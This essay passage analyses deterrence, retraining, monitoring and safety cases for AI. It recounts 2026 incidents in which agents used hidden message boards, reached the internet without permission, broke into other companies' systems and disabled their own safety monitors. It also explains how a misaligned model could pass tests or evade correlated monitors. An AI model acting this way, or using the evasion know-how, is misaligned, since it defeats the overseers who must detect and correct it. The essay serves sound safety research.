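Danaher's IEET post lists another doubt, that the system might think it is in a simulation. But Bostrom mentions this as something that might make incentives more viable. A system that wants only a few tokens could get them in a simulation as easily as anywhere else, so it has a reason to do whatever it thinks the simulators would reward. If it expects them to reward cooperation, it may cooperate even when it could take over the world. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible would care much less, since it could make far more of them in the real world and would plan for that case. The suspicion of being watched could therefore make deterrence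 more effective, even though it makes a honeypot's results hard to interpret.

### A model that developers retrain

Tax audits work because taxpayers fear the fine. Developers might instead retrain a model they catch misbehaving, and it isn't obvious that this would be a loss to the model. If a model's only goal is to finish its present task, its loss L from anything done to it next month is zero, and no audit rate will deter it.

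Training can still discourage misconduct in such a model, and the same inequality applies for a different reason. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more common if it earns more reward on average. If a form of cheating earns an extra reward of G when nobody notices and a penalty of L when the audit catches it, training discourages cheating only if qL > (1 − q)G. With a 1% audit rate and a penalty only 50 times the gain, training would make the model cheat more. Developers have an advantage over tax offices because they set the penalty themselves, and it can work even if the model doesn't know about it or fear it. But unlike deterrence, training can't prevent the first act of cheating, because it only responds to acts that have already happened.

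A model with goals that extend beyond its present task, by contrast, has a reason to avoid detection, since it may expect retraining to replace those goals and make them less likely to be achieved. Audits might deter it from violations that gain it little. But developers would be guessing at both G and L, because they know far less about a model's goals than inspectors know about a state's. The model could also respond to the threat of audits by hiding its violations better, which would lower q.

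Deterrence is weakest against the kind of act that random audits also fail to catch. If an act would put the model beyond its developers' reach, they could no longer retrain it, so the model would lose nothing if they discovered the act later. Only the chance that somebody stops the act in time would count towards q, so reviewers have to examine such acts before they take effect.

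## What developers do after catching a model in the act

Catching a model red-handed means getting evidence of a harmful attempt that is strong enough to act on. A monitor's flag is seldom enough on its own, because most flags for rare misconduct are false. A full record of the model's instructions, actions and written reasoning is much stronger evidence.

In *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace asked what people should do with a bad AI once they have it under control. She compared capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for better solutions but solves nothing by itself. Bostrom's tripwire has one automatic response, shutdown, which gives people time but leaves open Grace's question of how to use it.

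Developers can use evidence from catching a model in the act to stop the act, investigate its cause, retrain the model, and persuade other people that the danger is real. These uses can conflict. If a monitor stops an agent at its first suspicious command, the agent does no damage, but the record may show nothing worse than a mistake, which will persuade few people. Retraining changes the model that investigators want to study, so they need a copy of the original. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that after the July attack, the company quarantined the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the research model mainly responsible. Destroying the system, as in Danaher's summary of the tripwire, would also have destroyed the best evidence.

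OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Anthropic published the record of its own worst break-in so that others could analyse it. The evidence also reached state officials, whom the companies may have been less keen to persuade. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

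### Three questions an alarm leaves open

An alarm doesn't settle whether the act happened, whether the model meant to do it, or whether it will happen again.

OpenAI had several pieces of evidence in 2026 before it understood what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. According to Axios, the staff on call traced it to the message board and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, but it says the leaders responsible for the incident didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance. Another alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had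 announced the intrusion four days earlier.

These alarms were real, but nobody had connected them. The fourth of Anthropic's break-ins took place in January, but the company didn't find it until August, even though it held the records.

It is harder to establish what a model intended. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open, and Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic has since revised this account, saying it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements about them.

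The revision is based partly on a method called resampling. Investigators restart the model from a chosen point in the record, change some of the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, evidence that the target is real should stop the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 mostly failed this test. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the original had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

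Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore fix most of the problem with Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 would probably have interpreted them in its favour.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. This definition doesn't depend on what the model believed. If an outsider tricks an agent with planted instructions, the resulting act counts as instructed, and the agencies don't treat it as the primary cause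 of a control incident. If an agent exploits a gap that somebody left open by mistake, it can still be a control incident. Anthropic's configuration error therefore wouldn't have excluded its break-ins from the definition.

Developers need to run the same situation many times to find out whether an act will recur. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop whose participants worried that AI incidents are hard to reproduce, because a system may respond differently under similar conditions. A single rerun is therefore unreliable, but a hundred can show roughly how often the act occurs. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic resampled the incident, the model kept attacking in most of the other runs, so the original stop may have been luck.

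Anthropic also built a simulated version of the kind of exercise involved in these incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in roughly 30%. Anthropic is careful about applying these figures to the real world. In its replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

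The chance of recurrence also depends on the tasks. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI could presumably have prevented much of the trouble by removing them. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that each exercise has a solution (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't change how the model will behave when a customer accidentally gives it an impossible task.

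### Retraining until the alarm stops

The obvious next step is to train the model not to repeat the behaviour. Developers can penalise whatever the monitor flags until the flags disappear. But this penalises flagged behaviour, which isn't the same as bad behaviour.

Suppose a model cheats 1,000 times in a batch of work. It mentions the cheating in its written reasoning 900 times, and a monitor that reads the reasoning catches all 900. After training, the monitor catches only 9 cases. This could have happened in at least two ways.

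| | Cheating the monitor catches | Cheating it misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After, if the model cheats less | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| After, if the model stops mentioning it | 9 | 991 | 1,000 |

Alarms fall by 99% in both cases. In the first, cheating falls by 89%, which is a real improvement. The monitor now catches only about 8% of the remaining cheating, down from 90%, because most of what remains are cases it could never detect. In the second, the model cheats as much as before, and the monitor now misses almost all of it.

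A second detector can distinguish the two cases, as long as the developers never use it in training. If it catches half of all cheating whatever the model writes, it will find about 500 cases before training and either 55 or 500 afterwards. Anthropic used a similar held-out test to check whether biased reasoning had declined in its newer models. But a held-out test gradually loses its value if developers keep choosing the training method that scores best on it.

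Anthropic tries hard to avoid rewarding or penalising models for their written reasoning, because doing so might teach them to hide what they really think. In the spring of 2026, it discovered that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its training runs. When it later added a classifier to its reinforcement learning to catch escape attempts, it modified the classifier so that training wouldn't encourage models to evade it.

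Developers can also return to an earlier copy of the model. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to a "reviewer" even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty, having learned to produce the outward signs of honesty that the reward could measure. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks. This avoids teaching the model to hide a habit, because the earlier copy doesn't have the habit yet. But it works only if developers notice early, and each day they don't adds to the training they have to discard.

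Developers can also look for the cause in the training tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, didn't misbehave as much. This suggests that removing tasks that reward cheating can prevent some of the misconduct itself, not just its visible signs. Such tasks don't explain every problem, since Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

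OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a larger improvement on honeypots made from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, while Astra never tried. OpenAI had concentrated on training Astra to respect restrictions, so the result may well reflect a real change. But like OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the test imitates an incident the company had already studied, so it is weaker evidence about new kinds of misconduct.

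### Were the developers impatient?

The two companies stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, and the record is a fair test of Bostrom's worry about impatient developers.

| Company | What stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity evaluations, around the incident of 5 July | By 8 July |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
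| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, in late September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | By 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks |

On one reading, the alarms led OpenAI to halt work at great expense. OpenAI said in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and reviewed each piece of work before letting it continue. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically because of cybersecurity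 concerns. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

On the other reading, everything important was running again within weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest run 39 days after it connected its agents to Hugging Face. The September pause, which began after an agent contacted an outside chatbot in a breach that month, lasted less than two weeks.

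The length of a pause is a poor measure of impatience, since a company could repair a simple fault properly in an afternoon. Bostrom was concerned with whether people fix the fault before they restart. By this standard, the worst decision of the year was made quietly in early July. OpenAI's security team blocked one of the agents' known routes, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected software, but the evaluations then resumed with a model that had the same tendencies as before. By 8 July its agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

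This is very close to Bostrom's token change, except that nobody seems to have made it out of impatience. The people in charge thought they were repairing a security fault in software and hadn't understood that the fault was also in the model. Bostrom imagined managers who override an alarm they understand, but OpenAI restarted the system in July because its managers didn't understand what the alarm meant.

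When OpenAI restarted training in August, it required stronger isolation, expanded its monitoring and ran smaller experiments before resuming the largest run. The September breach still came within about a month, though it was far less serious than the July incident. OpenAI described it as the first incident of its kind since July, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

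For the October restart, OpenAI used what Bostrom called boxing. It announced on 23 October that it would train its most advanced models without any internet access until it had adequate safeguards, citing the current state of alignment research as one reason. It therefore restarted training without claiming that the models would behave well if they got out. After the July attack, it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, but AI agents assigned to look for weaknesses found a way to some form of internet access through almost all of these connections. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that it used its strongest models for this work.

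That is one answer to Grace's question. OpenAI got useful work from models it didn't fully trust by having them search for holes in their own box. Developers can verify any hole a model reports, but they can't easily tell whether it has reported every hole it found.

### Who decides when to restart

All of these pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided when to end them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

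Anthropic still paused some of its work that summer, even after giving up the pledge. But the pauses covered only particular evaluations and training environments, and no rule announced in advance determined how long they would last. Anthropic distinguishes between a company putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions and an industry slowing down together, which it says requires coordination with governments and some means of verification. This responds to Grace's old worry about less careful rivals.

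The October government practices cover restarting in more detail. They advise companies to decide in advance how to respond to specific situations and to build systems that enforce those decisions automatically, which would leave less to the judgement of tired or hurried staff. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for misconduct. Before restarting any agents, they should preserve the model and its environment for investigators and check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. A company that followed this advice would treat a monitor outage as a reason to shut down, whereas Bostrom's tripwire acts only when it detects a problem.

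But the practices are voluntary, and the company still decides whether to proceed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that work should start or resume only when leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, a condition that Bostrom's impatient managers would have met. Parnes (2026), a security executive, also objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Anthropic's fourth incident supports his concern, since the company could not warn anyone about a break-in it hadn't yet found.

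Outside investigators can check a company's account, within limits that the company helps to set. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research. For their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the attack, and Redwood Research notes that all other questions were out of scope. The investigators could describe in detail what the agents did, but it wasn't their job to judge why OpenAI had restarted the evaluations.

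Anthropic gave METR broader terms for its own incidents. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Longer access doesn't guarantee that a company will act on what investigators find, or that they can confirm it has. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified this.

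Both companies have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could watch a decision to restart as it happened, which an investigator who arrives a month later can't do. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess. This objection is strong, because an evaluator who could lose a large client also has a reason to be satisfied with the level of risk.

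### Tens of thousands of incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got past monitors or other safeguards. Mother Jones, which relays the figure from Axios, adds that most of the results aren't public and that the incidents aren't known to have caused tangible harm. Many come from internal tests that the companies designed to provoke such behaviour.

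The total is hard to interpret without knowing how much activity it came from. Twenty thousand incidents would be a rate of 2% if there were a million runs, but one in 50,000 if there were a billion. Tests designed to provoke misconduct also produce far more of it than ordinary work does. The figure is a better measure of how much the companies have to investigate than of how dangerous their models are.

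That workload is large in any case, since investigating 20,000 incidents at one person-day each would occupy 80 people for a year. The METR and Redwood team needed six days for part of one incident. Companies will have to rank incidents by severity, as they already rank flags, and will look closely at only a few. The government practices call for severity scores and cover near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents but didn't.

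Bostrom wanted people to respond to a triggered tripwire by stopping the project until somebody had found and repaired the fault. No company could respond to every one of these incidents that way, because its project would never run. Developers therefore need to decide beforehand which kinds of incident are serious enough to stop a project, and how frequent smaller incidents must become before they also justify stopping it.

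Repeated incidents could make the evidence more persuasive, however. A company can explain away one break-in as a configuration error, as Anthropic initially did. That would be much harder if the same model took harmful actions in 80% of reruns, or if similar incidents kept occurring in different environments built by different people.

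## What a clean record proves if the system may be hiding its aims

When a model attacks in 80% of reruns, its developers know they have a problem. Good behavior in every run is less conclusive, because a system with bad aims may also have reasons to behave well.

### Why a misaligned system might pass

The argument starts with a system whose aims its developers would reject, and adds three premises:

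- The system knows or suspects that it is in a test.
- It has something to gain by passing.
- It is able to pass.

If all three are true, the system passes, just as a system with good aims would.

If behaving well barely hinders its aims, a system may do so whenever it thinks people might be watching, even if it isn't certain that it is being tested. A system cautious enough to treat every situation as a possible test would never misbehave. The danger lies in opportunities that nobody can stage convincingly, such as real control over the computers the system runs on.

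A system has reason to hide its aims during a test only if it cares about what happens afterwards. A model that cares only about its present task will cheat in a test whenever cheating helps, so tests are good at catching it.

Passing is also harder than it sounds, because a single slip can give the system away. A system that slips once in 1,000 tests has only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without slipping. It may have to disguise its reasoning as well as its actions. Bostrom thinks a sufficiently intelligent system might manage this even if programmers were reading its thoughts, and could quickly hide the moment it first thought of deceiving them. This is plausible for a superintelligence but much less so for a system that has only just learned to plan.

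### Danaher's objection

Taken to its limit, the argument seems to mean that no evidence could count against the fear of AI. Danaher's 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this to a dispute about God. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. A deer dying unseen in a forest fire seems to suffer for nothing, so they conclude that it probably does, and that this counts against God's existence. Sceptical theists reply that people can't draw that conclusion, because God may have reasons they are unable to understand.

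Danaher thinks Bostrom argues in the same way. Critics say that a system that seems safe in repeated tests probably is safe, and Bostrom replies that it may be following a plan too long-term and deceptive for people to detect. Danaher also made the comparison in a shorter piece for the IEET.

Critics of sceptical theism imagine someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If any suffering might serve some greater good, that person cannot know whether to help. Danaher sees a similar paralysis about AI, especially if a system can hide its abilities as well as its aims. He asks whether Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, might already be dangerous and biding its time.

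He draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. Perhaps the suspicion is absurd, like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has only risen on previous days, and developers should go on trusting careful tests. Or perhaps the suspicion is right, in which case Bostrom isn't worried enough and people should shut down AI research altogether.

The comparison with the sun is weak, because the sun has nothing to gain by rising only while people are watching. Danaher has a better point when he complains that Bostrom doesn't make clear how much evidence of safety would satisfy him. But the paralysis doesn't follow. If a system might be hiding its aims, passing a test may not lower the chance that it is dangerous, but it doesn't raise that chance either. People had good reasons to think Watson harmless before anyone tested it for treachery, since IBM had built it to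 answer quiz questions. Developers of today's agents have less reason to assume their models are harmless, because some of those models have already broken into other companies.

### How much a pass is worth

Tests can still count as evidence, but the share of misaligned systems that would pass regardless limits how strong that evidence can be. Danaher suggests that a 5% or 10% risk may be worth taking seriously when humanity's survival is at stake, so 10% is a reasonable starting figure.

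Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI systems are misaligned. The other 9,000 pass every test, while each misaligned system has a 50% chance of passing any given test, independently of its other results. About 500 misaligned systems pass the first test, 250 pass the first two, and one passes all ten. That leaves roughly 9,001 systems with a perfect record, one of them misaligned, so ten passes cut the chance that a system is misaligned from 10% to about 0.01%.

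Now suppose that 800 of the 1,000 misaligned systems recognise every test and always pass. The tests soon remove the other 200, but the 800 remain. After ten tests, the chance that a system with a perfect record is misaligned is about 8% (800/9,800), and further tests don't lower it.

If p is the starting chance of misalignment and r is the share of misaligned systems that always pass, the chance can't fall below

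pr / (1 − p + pr).

| Misaligned systems that always pass (r) | Lowest chance of misalignment after any number of passes, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

Tests are worthless only in the bottom row, the case that troubles Danaher. But even if just 1% of misaligned systems always pass, no number of passed tests can lower the probability of misalignment below about 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% that ten tests seemed to achieve.

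The result depends heavily on whether the same systems recognise every test. Suppose instead that every misaligned system recognises a random 80% of tests and passes half of the rest, so that it passes 90% overall. After ten tests, about 349 of the 1,000 misaligned systems are left, and the chance of misalignment is still 3.7%. After 50, only about five are left and the chance is below 0.06%, so developers still learn from the tests, though more slowly than if the systems recognised none of them.

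For this reason, developers can't get r from the rate at which a model voices suspicion. In Siren, that rate was a share of scenarios, but r is a share of misaligned systems.

A bathroom scale has the same two kinds of error. Averaging many readings reduces random variation, but if the scale always reads two kilos light, a thousand readings will give a precise but wrong average. More trials don't reduce an error that all the trials share.

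To get below the 8% limit, developers need a different kind of evidence. If examining a model's internal workings exposed 90% of the misaligned systems that pass every behavioural test, only 80 of the 800 would remain, and the chance of misalignment would fall to 80/9,080, or about 0.9%. Adding more behavioural tests, however many, would not lower it as much.

Tests can share a blind spot even if no system is hiding anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built better tests. If every test is short, adding more short tests won't reveal what a model does after several days of work.

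Some troublesome models do fail their tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. For example, it was more deceptive about which actions it had taken. OpenAI shelved it partly because of these results. But this model deceived people clumsily, so catching it is little evidence that the tests would catch a skilled deceiver. In the example with 10,000 systems, the share of misaligned systems that are skilled at passing rises from 80% before the tests to practically all of those left afterwards.

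### Detectors that fail together

Adding monitors has the same limit as adding tests. Suppose a company has three monitors, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of dangerous actions. But if 8% of dangerous actions look harmless to every monitor, and only the remaining misses are independent, the three together still miss about 8%. The second and third monitors then raise the detection rate only from 90% to about 92%. If each monitor also flags 1% of harmless actions, using three could produce almost three times as many false alarms as using one.

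The Anthropic monitor missed the attack because it treated Mythos 5's claims about a simulation as true. A second monitor that relied on the same claims would probably have missed it too.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system whose first layer consists of activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full transcript. The probes are valuable here because they don't depend on what the model writes. The reviewers and investigators rely on more similar evidence, and a model that never writes down its intention to cheat is harder for both to catch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour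 from a model's reasoning and actions. The company measures it during training and again before deployment.

The arrangement of the layers also matters. If three independent monitors each catch 90% of dangerous actions and any of them can raise the alarm, together they catch 99.9%. If each checks only what the previous one flagged, they catch only the actions that all three flag, about 73%. Developers still build such chains because they reduce false alarms.

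Babcock and his co-authors wanted their layers of containment to differ for a related reason, so that a fault in one would not open the whole system. But detectors can also fail together if somebody or something turns them off. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had switched off monitoring, for reasons it had not yet established, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. Like Bostrom's tripwire, a monitor works only if the system can't disable it. A monitor that is off raises no alarms, so developers can trust a clean record only if they have separate evidence that the monitor was running.

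### How far developers can rely on detection

Few people on either side of the debate think detection is enough by itself. Babcock and colleagues hoped developers would use containment to work on two more lasting protections. One is value learning, in which a system learns what people value and promotes it. The other is corrigibility, in which a system helps its makers find and correct its faults, or at least doesn't resist. A system with both properties would not need containment, but Babcock and colleagues think developers are very unlikely to get either right on the first try. Detection could give developers a second try, but its value depends on whether they use the extra time to solve the underlying problem.

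A more pessimistic view is that detection works only below some level of capability. Babcock and his co-authors cite a saying in computer security, Schneier's Law, that anyone can invent a security system "that he himself cannot break". Similarly, developers' inability to tell a honeypot from a real opportunity is poor evidence that a more capable system couldn't. Developers can keep checking where their methods begin to fail if abilities grow gradually, but after a sudden jump, earlier tests may be little guide to how the current system will behave.

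OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that the company finds monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before crossing the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria focused on whether people can still monitor the model. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew.

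This is a sensible way to treat a method that may stop working, if someone can measure how close a model is to the limit. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much harder to monitor without its perplexity changing.

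A company may raise the level at which detection fails by using more capable models as monitors, but it may also become less confident in what those monitors report.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that control research addresses the wrong danger. Many of its supporters hope to use early advanced systems to work out how to align much stronger ones. Wentworth thinks the most likely failure is that these systems, without scheming, produce research that looks convincing but is wrong. People miss the mistakes, rely on the research to build a superintelligence, and lose control of it. Even a perfect detector of scheming would find nothing at any stage of this failure.

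One reply is that people can't easily correct poor research if they suspect the system that produced it of sabotage, because they can't be sure that any improvement is real. Pointing out mistakes should improve the work of a system that is trying to help, so ruling out sabotage makes the problem Wentworth cares about easier to solve. Control methods also address harm that is already happening. The break-ins of 2026 didn't require a superintelligence, and better monitoring might have stopped some of them.

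These are good reasons to do some control research, but they leave much of Wentworth's objection unanswered. He is worried about faults that reviewers can't recognise, and paying them to read more of the same research wouldn't help.

### Safety cases

If no single kind of evidence is enough, developers need a way to combine several. Other industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The case for a passenger lift might claim that the cabin won't fall, because the cable can hold many times the load and the brakes will catch the cabin if the cable snaps. Test records would support each reason, and an inspector who doubts the conclusion can look for the weak one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI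 systems as well as releasing them.

OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Ideally, this would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

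Under the guidelines, training should make a model less likely to attempt something harmful, containment should make an attempt less likely to succeed, and monitoring should let people stop it in time. To use invented numbers, suppose the developers estimate an 8% chance that a model will attempt a breakout, a 5% chance that its containment fails, and a 20% chance that monitoring then fails to stop it in time. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.08%. Developers following the AI control approach would assume that the model will make the attempt, which raises the risk to 1% but lets them make their case without relying on the model's clean record.

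The multiplication is also the step most likely to be wrong, because a model skilled enough to get through the containment may be skilled enough to get past the monitors. If monitoring fails in 80% of the cases where containment has already failed, the risk is 0.32%, four times as high. A safety case therefore has to defend both the failure rate for each safeguard and the claim that the safeguards fail independently.

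OpenAI's guidelines address some of these weaknesses. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further work. They should also store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

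The veto partly addresses Bostrom's worry about impatient managers, since a single cautious leader can stop a run. But all the leaders with a veto work for the company, and a dissent is useful only if the dissenter can find the faults.

Thezvi thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it did everything on the list, but he doubts that this would be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is uneasy about relying on a list of risks. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if somebody prevents it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. This would be an improvement, because a record of harm done leaves out attempts that the model abandoned.

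The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. OpenAI requires separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before release. It says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and that alignment matters more as the model gains wider access. But a system hiding its aims would have been waiting for wider access, and much of the evidence for its alignment would come from tests it had already passed.
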